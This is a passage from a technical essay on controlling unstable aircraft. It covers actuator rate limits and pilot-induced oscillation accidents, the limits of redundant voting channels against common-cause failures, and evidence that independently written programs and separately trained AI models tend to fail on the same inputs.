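The X-59 is about half as unstable as the X-29 but not much easier to control, because its structure also starts to vibrate at about half the frequency, around 33 radians per second. This leaves a narrow frequency band in which to control the aircraft's motion without exciting the structure. Grauer explains that the narrow band rules out the simple lead compensation that helped the X-29's backup.

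The X-59's engineers began with the standard military margins and found them hard to meet in parts of the flight envelope. Those margins are meant to cover an aircraft's whole service life, so the engineers worked out lower requirements for the X-59's particular mission. Grauer analysed 203 flight conditions in the most unstable configuration. The phase margin was about 40 degrees over much of the envelope and about 30 in places, which he judged acceptable.

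The X-29 and X-59 both needed relief from the same standard, but for different reasons. Nobody could find a controller for the X-29 that complied, while engineers argued that the X-59 needed less margin because it was a research aircraft with a limited mission. A safety case could justify either decision, but only by explaining why the smaller margin was enough for the stated use.

Stein's formula would have been a poor basis for that explanation. When Grauer estimated the X-59's bandwidth from its hardware, the formula predicted lower sensitivity peaks than the detailed models did. He concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design.

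### When the actuators cannot keep up

These margins apply to small disturbances. For large ones, the actuator's top speed also matters. A control surface following a sinusoidal command of amplitude A and frequency ω must reach a speed of Aω, and it falls behind the command if the actuator can't move that fast.

National Academies Press' *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* describes how suddenly this happens. Up to its rate limit, the surface follows its command with a small, nearly constant lag. With a slightly larger command, the surface spends most of each cycle moving at top speed in one direction or the other, and the lag becomes large. The pilot of a fly-by-wire aircraft may feel no sign of this through the stick.

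Test crews met this cliff on the F-14 fighter when they tried a backup control mode that cut how fast the tail could move from 35 to 10 degrees per second. They approached a tanker in careful steps, and the aircraft handled well until it was about five feet from the refuelling basket. On contact it pitched so violently that it finished above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. Data from a later flight with a similar upset showed that the pilot's inputs had tripled in the last few seconds, as he switched from holding formation to aiming at the basket.

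The YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, crashed at Edwards Air Force Base on 25 April 1992 after a similar oscillation. The pilot raised the landing gear while climbing away from a low pass. Michael Dornheim's *Aviation Week* account of the Air Force investigation, reprinted in *F-22 Prang at NAS Fallon, Nevada* (2018), explains that this switched the aircraft to a different set of control gains. Pushing the stick fully forward then commanded a pitch rate of 10.5 degrees per second instead of 2.6. The software also added a temporary nose-up bias to smooth the change, so the nose rose unexpectedly when the pilot released the stick.

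The pilot pushed forward again, and the tail reached its maximum rate of 60 degrees per second. The aircraft was oscillating at 4.2 radians per second, and at that frequency the tail could follow a smooth swing of only about 14 degrees either way. The investigators found that the rate limit added 0.3 seconds of lag. The aircraft hit the runway 7.5 seconds after the oscillation began, and the pilot survived.

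Nothing on the YF-22 had broken. In a simulator, similar oscillations died away when the pilot let go of the stick, which suggests that the computers could still stabilise the aircraft by themselves. The failure was in the control loop that included the pilot. However, according to National Academies Press, piloted simulations could not recreate the accident itself.

The Swedish Gripen fighter had less room for such errors because its airframe was unstable. Stein puts its rate of divergence at about half the X-29's. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, and investigators attributed the loss to oscillations in which the actuators reached their limits. Saab, the manufacturer, redesigned the control law. A second Gripen crashed during a display in Stockholm in August 1993.

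In the second accident, the pilot rolled sharply to level the wings. The surfaces reached the end of their travel and then their top speed, the aircraft rolled further than he expected, and he reversed the stick. The delay between a stick movement and the aircraft's pitch response rose from less than 100 milliseconds to about 800. The stabilising loops could do little while the surfaces were saturated, and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds. If a was about 3, as Stein's comparison implies, an uncorrected deviation would have grown elevenfold during an 800-millisecond delay.

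Rate limits cause more trouble on unstable aircraft because the pilot's commands and the stabilising signals move the same surfaces, as the patent *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system* points out. If the pilot's commands use all of an actuator's available speed, none is left for stabilising the aircraft. *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft* (Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson, 1996) reports that the Gripen's control system typically provides a phase margin of 45 degrees, and that a saturated rate limiter drastically reduces it. An aircraft that meets the standard for small disturbances can therefore lose its margin in a large one.

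A rate limit acts like a lower available bandwidth for large movements, so Stein's formula gives a rough idea of its effect. Halving the available bandwidth Ωₐ squares the smallest possible peak, so a peak of 1.4 becomes about 2, and another halving makes it almost 4. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) describes how Saab's engineers addressed the added lag with phase compensation in the software limiters. Stein notes that the second redesign succeeded and that the aircraft went into production.

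A gust can start the same process. In September 2004 a developmental F-22 flew through the wake of an F-16 and began to pitch up and down with growing force. FlightGlobal's *Wake turbulence led to overstressing and $3.6 million-worth of damage to airframe* reports that the tail moved at its maximum rate throughout but could not stop the oscillation. The aircraft landed safely. According to the U.S. Air Force's *flight control deficiency causes Raptor damage* (2005), investigators blamed a deficiency in the flight-control system that let the aircraft exceed its set limits.

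### Why time to double is not enough

Even a published time to double would not be enough to determine how hard the F-117 was to control. In the one-variable model, the time to double depends only on a, but the recoverable region also depends on b and U. Two aircraft with the same time to double can therefore differ greatly in the largest gust they can survive.

Schuler and Dahl (1982) reached a similar conclusion about handling in *Proposed Revisions to MIL-F-8785C Related to Flight Safety of Augmented Aircraft*. They found that a criterion based on time to double alone is invalid, because other parts of the aircraft's pitch response also affect how well a pilot can cope. Working for Boeing on an update to the American military's handling standard, they asked pilots to rate simulated unstable aircraft during approach and landing. They varied the instability, control sensitivity and turbulence,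 among other things. Their evidence comes mainly from a ground simulator, with some flight data, and concerns human pilots rather than computers.

In his lecture, Stein compared the X-29 with the Chernobyl nuclear reactor. He estimated from the reactor's final power surge in 1986 that its unstable pole was between 1.5 and 2 radians per second. The power therefore took 0.35 to 0.46 seconds to double, three or four times as long as a deviation in the X-29 takes to double. But the automatic controller could not stop the surge, because the operators had withdrawn most of the control rods and the available ones acted too weakly and slowly, even when driven back in at full speed.

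### Whether computers remove the trade-off

*How AI can help design your company like a stealth aircraft* (2025), a business article co-written by Henry King, draws a much more optimistic lesson from the F-117. It argues that designers once had to trade performance against stability because humans could not fly very unstable aircraft, and that fly-by-wire removed this constraint. It claims that AI now does the same for companies, which can design for performance and "activate AI to take care of the instability".

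Stein puts the useful bandwidth of a person balancing a stick at 10 to 15 radians per second, and that of the X-29's control system at 40. In the simplest version of his calculation, which assumes equal sensitivity at all usable frequencies, the smallest possible peak in sensitivity is e^(πp/Ωₐ), where p is the instability and Ωₐ is the available bandwidth. For an instability of 6 radians per second, this peak is almost 5 for a person with a bandwidth of 12, and 1.6 for the X-29's system. The faster system can manage about three times as much instability with the same peak, and this gain made aircraft like the F-117 practical.

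However, such a gain shifts the trade-off without removing it. The X-29's designers had fast computers and automated design tools but still ended up with less margin than the standard required. More computing power would not have made the tail actuator faster. Replacing the control law with a learned one would help only if the old law left some of the hardware's capability unused.

The original controller may well leave some achievable performance unused. Lead compensation raised the X-29's effective bandwidth, and a learned controller might find a similar improvement that its designers had missed. It might also use information the original controller lacked, such as a measurement of a gust ahead of the aircraft. A designer could use either improvement to allow more instability or to increase the margin, but not both at once.

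### Where the linear result stops

Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy point out in *What's New is What's Old* that Bode's integral constrains a designer who changes the controller's basic form as well as one who only retunes it. But the version given here covers only linear systems with a single feedback loop and a fixed control law. In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the response, which is generally not true of a neural network.

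Near a steady flight condition, the difference often disappears. A small disturbance changes the network's inputs slightly, and if the network is smooth, its output changes in proportion. Engineers can calculate these proportions, which are the network's local equivalents of k₁ and k₂. They can work out its phase margin as they would for a written law, and Bode's integral applies in full. If the network has memory and is itself unstable, its unstable poles add to the total.

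This reasoning fails for large disturbances, because the network's response at one angle of attack doesn't determine its response at another. It also fails if the output jumps abruptly, or if the network keeps learning in flight and so changes the control law. In these cases, the integral no longer rules out better performance than a linear controller could achieve, and engineers can no longer use the standard margins as evidence of safety. Saab's phase compensation shows that a nonlinear rule can be useful when the actuators saturate. A network might learn a similar rule, but it might equally learn one that behaves well in small gusts and badly in large ones.

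In the one-variable model, no controller, learned or not, can recover from a deviation larger than bU/a or correct any deviation during an outage. A real aircraft's instability and control power change with speed and angle of attack, so engineers would have to map the boundary of recoverable deviations instead of calculating it from a formula. To measure a learned controller's margins, they would also have to simulate disturbances of several sizes at each flight condition, adding delay and changing the strength of the controller's output until the aircraft went out of control.

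## What redundant channels protect against and what they miss

An unstable aircraft can tolerate only a very short gap in control, so the F-117 had four channels to keep its control system working when parts of it failed.

### How four channels vote

Suppose the nose is pitching up at about 2 degrees per second, and the gyros in the four channels read 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 9.7. The computers exchange these readings many times a second. In a common scheme, they discard the highest and lowest readings and average the other two, which gives 2.15. The faulty gyro therefore has almost no effect, even in the first cycle after it fails.

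Removing the faulty channel takes longer. The computers compare each reading with the selected value and stop using a channel if its reading differs by more than a set threshold for a set time. The threshold allows for harmless differences, since no two gyros are identical and computers with separate clocks read them at slightly different moments. The waiting time keeps the computers from dropping a healthy channel because of a burst of electrical noise.

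After one failure, three channels remain and the computers use the middle reading. If a second channel fails, the other two still agree, so the computers can reject the odd value and continue with two. After a third failure, the two remaining readings disagree, and the computers can detect the fault but can't tell which channel is wrong by comparing them. Averaging the two doesn't solve this. If the true rate is 2 and the faulty channel reads 9.7, the average is nearly three times the true rate. Unless some other test identifies the good channel, the pilot may lose the aircraft.

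This sequence assumes that channels fail one at a time and in different ways. If two of the four fail together and give the same wrong value, the vote is tied. If three do, the computers reject the only correct channel.

The AFTI/F-16, an F-16 that NASA, the Air Force and the Navy used to test new flight-control technology, had three channels. Earlier systems needed at least four to keep working fully after any two failures, as Mackall (1988) explains in *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System*. When only two of the AFTI/F-16's channels remained, its computers tested themselves to find the good one. The specification required a 95 per cent chance that the system would still work fully after a second failure of the same kind of device.

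The Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter has four digital computers working in parallel. Hanley, Dunaway and Lawson report in *Operational Lessons Learned from the F/A-18E/F* that several similar failures can occur before the pilot notices any loss of stability. The fighter's designers were able to leave out the heavy mechanical backup that earlier versions carried.

### When failures share a cause

Suppose each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any flight hour, and the aircraft crashes if three of the four fail. There are four ways to pick the three. If the failures are independent, the chance of a crash in any hour is about

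4 × (1/10,000)³ = 4 × 10⁻¹²,

or 4 in a trillion. The assumed failure rate is realistic. According to Mackall, the AFTI/F-16's three computers had three failures in 6,200 hours of ground operation, which is one failure per 6,200 hours for each computer.

If 1 per cent of channel failures have a cause that disables all four channels at once, the chance of a crash from such a cause is 1 per cent of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in a million. That is 250,000 times the chance from independent failures. Engineers call the fraction of failures with a shared cause beta. Unless beta is tiny, shared causes account for most of the crash risk.

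| Share of channel failures with a common cause | Chance of a crash per flight hour |
|---|---|
| None | 4 in a trillion |
| 0.001% | 1 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

A fifth channel would improve only the top row noticeably. If each channel failed a tenth as often, crashes from independent failures would fall to a thousandth of their original number, but crashes from common causes would fall only to a tenth. Engineers usually have to estimate beta by judgement because shared failures are too rare to provide enough data.

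The figure of 4 in a trillion also assumes that someone finds and repairs each failed channel within the hour. If faults could stay hidden for 100 hours, each channel would have about a 1 per cent chance of failing in that time. The chance of at least three failing would be about 4 in a million, or an average of 4 in 100 million per hour. That is 10,000 times the original figure, even without a common cause.

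### The F-117's crosswired gyros

On 20 April 1982 the Lockheed test pilot Bob Riedenauer took off for the acceptance flight of the first production F-117. The Air Force historian Rick Shea writes in *Bandit 103, instumental to F-117 development, passes* (2007) that the aircraft was 30 feet up when Riedenauer found its pitch and yaw controls reversed. The aircraft flipped and hit the ground, breaking both his legs. Investigators found that someone had crosswired the pitch and yaw rate gyros.

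A simplified model shows why this was so violent. Let q be the pitch rate and r the yaw rate. The control law is meant to oppose each with strength k, so that q′ = −kq and r′ = −kr, and both motions die away. If the gyros are swapped, the computers use the yaw rate to control pitch and the pitch rate to control yaw:

q′ = −kr and r′ = −kq.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (q − r)′ = k(q − r), so any difference between the two rates grows exponentially. The stronger the intended damping, the faster the aircraft goes out of control. Crosswiring could therefore make even a stable airframe unstable.

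A shorter account, *F-117 pioneer dies at age 70* (Shea, 2007), describes the reversed controls without mentioning the wiring. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 138781* (2011) gives the cause as incorrect assembly after a design change altered the order of the inputs to the flight-control computer. The accounts are compatible, because a worker who followed the old order could have crosswired the gyros. But the ASN entry was written by a user of the site who cited only Wikipedia, so the crosswiring is much better established than the reason for it.

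None of these accounts gives the number of channels affected. If only one had been crosswired, it would have disagreed with the other three and the computers should have ignored it. So at least two were probably crosswired, and more likely all four, since workers following an outdated order would have made the same mistake in each channel.

Comparing the channels before take-off would not have exposed the error, because every rate gyro on a parked aircraft reads about zero, whichever input it feeds. To find it, engineers would have had to rotate each gyro in turn and check that the correct control surface moved in the correct direction.

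### One power interruption and three frozen sensors

An F-22 crashed on take-off from Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, on 20 December 2004. It had three rate sensor assemblies, which measured its rotation in pitch, roll and yaw. The US Air Force's *Flight control system problem caused F/A-22 crash* (2005) reports that all three failed because their power was interrupted for less than a second, and that the aircraft could not fly without them.

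The pilot had started the engines and run a diagnostic test, which the aircraft passed. He then shut the engines down for maintenance, leaving the auxiliary power unit running. He believed this unit supplied the flight controls continuously, so he did not repeat the test after restarting. He ejected seconds before the aircraft hit the ground. The summary in the US Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation, F/A-22 S/N 00-4014* notes that most of the F-22 personnel investigators interviewed shared his belief about the power unit. It attributes his decision not to repeat the test partly to ambiguous technical instructions.

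Stephen Trimble reports in *Flight International* that the sensor assemblies could register a momentary loss of power as a command to enter test mode, in which they froze. Lockheed had already returned about 20 units to the manufacturer because it suspected this fault. In earlier events, only one or two units had frozen at a time, and a warning light had come on. When all three froze, there was no warning, probably because their readings matched.

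The three units had the same flaw and lost power at the same moment. Anyone who treated the earlier failures as independent would have calculated that a triple failure was extremely unlikely. Those failures could also have looked like evidence that the redundancy worked, since the system had detected each one.

### Wet sensors on the B-2

A B-2 bomber crashed while taking off from Guam on 23 February 2008. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-2 Felled By Sensor Problem*, moisture had entered three of the bomber's 24 air-data sensors, whose readings then disagreed with those of the other 21. The maintainers' procedure removed this disagreement, which had correctly indicated a problem.

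Stars and Stripes' *Report faults computer in Guam B-2 crash* explains that maintainers recalibrated the sensors whenever the 24 readings did not match. When they recalibrated wet sensors, the stored corrections no longer applied once the sensors dried. The flight computers then calculated the wrong airspeed and a negative angle of attack. They pitched the nose up about 30 degrees, and both pilots ejected.

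The 24 sensors did not all measure the same thing, which may be why the 21 dry ones did not outvote the three wet ones. KUAM's *B-2 bomber crash caused by moisture data error* quotes Major General Floyd Carpenter, who led the investigation, as saying that the sensors sat in groups of four at different places on the aircraft. The pressure differs from place to place, and the computers need those differences to calculate the angle of attack. A dry sensor in one place may therefore not reveal an error in another.

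Carpenter blamed the procedure rather than the technicians. The sensors had heaters that could dry them, and AviationPros' *Air Force* (2008) reports that he thought the crash could probably have been avoided if everyone in the B-2 programme had known to use the heaters first. The crash cost an estimated $1.4 billion.

### Healthy channels that disagreed

Voting can also go wrong when nothing is broken. On its 44th flight, the AFTI/F-16 was flying at 170 knots with the rudder pedals fully pressed. The control law faded out pedal commands below that speed. Sensor noise and slight timing differences between the three computers made their airspeed readings differ by about 3 knots, so each computer let through a different amount of pedal command.

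Those amounts became the starting values of integrators, parts of the control law that add up a signal over time. The computers' commands to the canards, small control surfaces near the nose, then steadily diverged. Each computer classified the other two as failed. The pilot landed using one channel, although no hardware had broken.

Engineers had tested these control modes on the ground for months. Mackall explains that the tests never produced a large enough difference in airspeed because nobody controlled or measured the noise and timing differences. The specification covered failed components but not the rejection of working ones. Mackall recommends that voting computers use the same input values.

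During a large sideslip on another flight, the fuselage shielded a probe on the side of the aircraft from the airflow. The system accepted the false reading until it crossed the failure threshold. Meanwhile, the three computers used the air data to update their control laws at different moments, so their commands differed. In some flight conditions, the bad reading would have made the whole digital system switch to its analogue backup. The project accepted the risk until it could change the software.

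The programmers also made a mistake in the voting. They changed the software so that the computers would vote on when to switch between parts of the control law. The computers voted correctly but did not use the result, and each continued to switch based on its own calculation. Extensive ground tests did not reveal the error, which appeared in flight.

In 175 hours of flight testing, the only hardware that failed was an electrical connector. Mackall thought that failures and failure warnings nobody could reproduce were a more significant problem than broken parts. More reliable hardware would not have prevented the trouble on flight 44.

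### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising over the Gulf of Mexico in smooth air when its nose pitched down without a command. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records. The autopilot corrected the pitch-down after four to five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA.

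An A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). The BEA notice suggests that the upset happened as control switched from one to the other. JetBlue identified the second computer as faulty and replaced it, according to the airline's service report in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026).

Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its instructions to airlines, *ATA 27* (2025), limit the problem to one type of ELAC running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight.

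The number of aircraft affected is easy to overstate. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported about 6,000 jets in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*. The US order covered 2,007 aircraft, but the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that only about 550 might need the change, which took about three hours of work per aircraft.

Radiation can cause a single event upset, in which one energetic particle changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Voting handles this kind of isolated fault well. The software engineer Dewi Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that if three channels perform the same calculation, an upset affects one and the other two outvote it. Software can give further protection. On the Airbus A380's landing gear, Daniels and his colleagues stored three copies of critical data so that the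 program could detect and restore a corrupted copy.

Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the channels did not cross-check and whose data had too little protection. This is a guess, but it would explain why earlier versions were unaffected. In an exchange reproduced in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (Daniels, 2025), the safety researcher Peter Ladkin found it astonishing that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". Evidence that one version tolerates radiation does not automatically apply to the next.

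Investigators have not confirmed the radiation explanation. The American investigators' preliminary report in January 2026 said that Airbus had identified the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. It gave no probable cause, and the investigation was still open in August 2026. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that experts disagree about whether radiation or the switch between computers was the root cause. Both could have contributed, since corrupted data might have triggered the switch.

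The passengers also benefited from a stable airframe. The X-29's deviations doubled about every 0.12 seconds, so four seconds without correct control would allow more than thirty doublings.

### What kind of failure each one was

| Case | Trigger | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| F-117, 1982 | Gyros connected to the wrong inputs | Assembly error |
| F-22, 2004 | Brief loss of power to all three sensor units | Shared environment, combined with a design error |
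| B-2, 2008 | Moisture during calibration | Shared environment, combined with a faulty procedure |
| AFTI/F-16, flight 44 | Small differences between healthy channels | Design error |
| A320, 2025 | Possibly one bit changed by radiation | Random fault, if Airbus is right, exposed by a design error |

Only the A320 case may have begun with a random fault in one channel. But these cases cannot show what share of all failures have a common cause. When voting removes a broken gyro and the aircraft lands normally, nobody publishes an accident report, so published cases overrepresent the failures that redundancy cannot handle.

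### Four copies of a learned controller

Suppose engineers installed the same trained neural network in all four flight-control channels of an aircraft like the F-117. The redundancy would protect against a broken gyro, a halted computer or a loose connector in one channel. It would also protect against radiation changing one of the thousands of numbers stored in one copy of the network. Even if that change badly altered the copy's response, the other three copies could outvote it.

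The copies would not protect against a mistake in what the network had learned. Given the same readings, all four would produce the same wrong command, and the vote would be unanimous. If the network responded dangerously to some rare condition once in 100,000 flight hours, so would the system of four. That rate is ten times the common-cause risk in the earlier calculation, and adding more copies would not reduce it.

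Four copies of a hand-written control law all contain the same mistakes, but engineers can inspect the law to look for them. After flight 44, they could trace the problem to a rule that faded out pedal commands at 170 knots. A network might have learned an equally abrupt change at some other speed, and engineers could not trace it to a line of code.

Abrupt changes in the network's output also make healthy channels disagree. When two channels' readings differ slightly, their commands differ by roughly that amount multiplied by how steeply the network responds. Suppose the channels' angle-of-attack readings differ by 0.1 degrees and the computers reject a channel whose surface command differs by 2 degrees. A network that moves the surface by more than 20 degrees for each degree of angle of attack would cause false rejections. Ground tests could miss this, as they did on the AFTI/F-16, if the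 simulated readings matched too closely.

Engineers could prevent most of these disagreements by following Mackall's advice to vote on the sensor readings first and then give every copy the same values. A network with memory would also need the same stored state in each channel, because different states can keep the commands different, as the AFTI/F-16's integrators did. If the computers also performed their arithmetic in the same order, healthy copies would give identical commands. Any difference would then indicate a hardware fault, making faults easier to detect than when each channel uses its own readings.

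However, every copy would then depend on the selected reading being right. Four learned controllers would have received the same false data as four hand-written ones from the F-117's crosswired gyros or the F-22's frozen sensors. Developers could train a network to recognise such faults, but only those they thought to simulate. Established precautions, such as separate power supplies and tests that each sensor moves the right surface, are just as useful with a learned controller because they do not depend on how the controller works.

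If a controller keeps learning in flight and each copy learns separately, the copies gradually diverge, and the computers may reject a healthy one. If the copies share every update, they stay comparable, but one bad update reaches all four channels. Engineers could avoid both problems by freezing the network before flight. They would still need at least one channel with a different design to protect against mistakes in the frozen network, and that helps only if the designs go wrong under different conditions.

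## Whether independent designs fail independently

### Building the channels differently

Identical channels share the same design mistakes, so designers usually turn to design diversity, building the channels differently so that one mistake is unlikely to affect them all. Separate teams can write the programs in different languages and for different processors. Designers can also use different physical principles, such as by checking an angle of attack calculated from air pressures against one measured by a pivoting vane.

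Spare copies work well for hardware because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same is not automatically true of software. A mistake in a program is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the wrong input arrives, so the benefit of running several programs depends on whether the same input makes them fail.

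Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes an early use of diversity on the Airbus A310 airliner. Two programs on separate microprocessors controlled its slats and flaps, the panels that extend from the wing for slow flight. If the programs' outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely. Swedish railways also ran pairs of programs and turned the signals red if the outputs differed.

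Those systems only had to detect a disagreement, because stopping was safe. An airliner that depends on its computers needs at least one of them to keep working. The fly-by-wire Airbus A320 has two kinds of computer that can move its elevators, with different processors and separately written software. The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each containing three different makes of processor. Boeing compiled the same source code for these processors with different compilers, which protects against a flaw in a processor or compiler but not against a mistake in the source code.

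### A million tests of 27 programs

Design diversity would be very effective if the versions failed independently, because the probability of them all failing together would be the product of their individual failure probabilities. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986.

Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Working alone, each student wrote a program for an anti-missile system that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 yes-or-no results with those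 of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But 1,255 inputs made more than one program fail. Of these, 551 made two programs fail, 343 made three fail, and two made eight fail. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been only 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

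Some pairs of programs were almost useless as checks on each other. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so if the two programs failed independently, we would expect less than one shared failure.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, accounted for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees.

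### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and three of his former students rejected the result. Avizienis had helped propose running several versions of a program and voting on their outputs. The four objected that the programmers were students who followed no common development method, that 200 tests were too few, and that a problem with a six-page specification was too small. UCLA's own experiment had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

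Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on average only seven times in 10,000 inputs, which was better than the rates UCLA had published. The students had already done their own testing, and the 200 tests only decided which programs entered the experiment. Their specification was short because it deliberately left the choice of algorithm open. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and dictated algorithms, which left less room for diversity.

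They also argued that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different mistakes, even in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. Testing independence requires counting coincident failures, and they found no evidence that UCLA had done so. NASA did count them, using 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the NASA team.

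The critics had a better case when they questioned how far the result generalizes. Knight and Leveson agreed that it came from a single problem, and they never concluded that diversity was useless. In their data, voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that voting would have cut the average to about one in a million. The observed rate with voting was more than 30 times that.

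### Inputs that are hard for everyone

David Eckhardt, who led the NASA work, and L. D. Lee had already explained in 1985 why programmers who never communicate can still produce dependent failures. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two teams working separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

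Assuming independence gives only the square of the average difficulty and leaves out the variance. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose one input in 1,000 is tricky, half of all programmers get it wrong, and nobody fails on anything else. A single program then fails on one input in 2,000. If programs failed independently, two of them would fail together on one input in 4 million, but here they do so on one in 4,000.

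Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to programs produced by different methods. The covariance between the two methods' difficulties then replaces the variance of difficulty. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two programs fail together less often than independence predicts, an advantage that a second team using the same method doesn't offer.

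### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Of the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests, 27 never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs calculated the circle passing through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in programs from different companies' agents and in different programming languages.

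Voting among three of the agents' programs reduced the average from 387 failures per million to 131. The students' programs averaged about 700 failures individually and about 40 in groups of three. The agents' programs were therefore more reliable individually but less reliable in groups. The comparison is rough because it covers one problem and a single bad program accounts for over half of the failures in each set. Still, the worst agent program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three failed 419 times, which suggests that voting removed the unusual mistakes and left the common one.

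### Why learned systems make the same mistakes

Much of the recent evidence on learned systems comes from language models answering questions, so its numbers do not apply directly to flight control. But it does test whether separately built networks fail on different inputs.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice would give 33 per cent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87 per cent for questions about Colombian law. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent on those questions, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation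 of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families classified pairs of sentences. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

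Kim and colleagues found more matching errors among models with the same developer or architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Hard inputs could explain part of this, because better models stop failing on the easy ones. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and found that difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. Models probably also absorb the same misconceptions from similar training text.

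For learned flight controllers, a shared simulator could introduce the same error into separate designs, as shared text can. An error like Lockheed's overestimate of yaw stability would affect every network trained in that simulator, whatever the network's architecture.

### How much ensembles help

An ensemble combines several separately trained networks by averaging their outputs or taking a vote among them. Averaging reduces the errors specific to each network but leaves any error they all share.

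In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much voting improved the reliability of programs written by 12 language models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The figure was only 24 per cent when all five came from the same model. Varying the instructions to the models made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, where a pilot would most need a second controller to be right.

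Choosing different families of models gave a smaller benefit than their lower correlation suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models err at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both err at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one set of measurements, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. Joint errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, partly because the models erred so often that many of their errors overlapped by chance.

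Controllers reliable enough to fly would rarely fail together by chance, so correlation between their failures would matter much more. The table applies the formula to two controllers with equal error rates.

| Error rate of each controller | Both err if independent | Both err if ρ = 0.26 | Both err if ρ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 4% | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 0.27% | 0.37% |
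| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 2.6 in a million | 3.6 in a million |

When errors are rare, the joint error rate is close to the individual error rate times the correlation, ρ. The correlation then acts like beta, the share of channel failures with a common cause. At a correlation of 0.26, a second controller would work in about three-quarters of the cases where the first failed. The correlation between real flight controllers could be higher or lower, and engineers would have to measure it.

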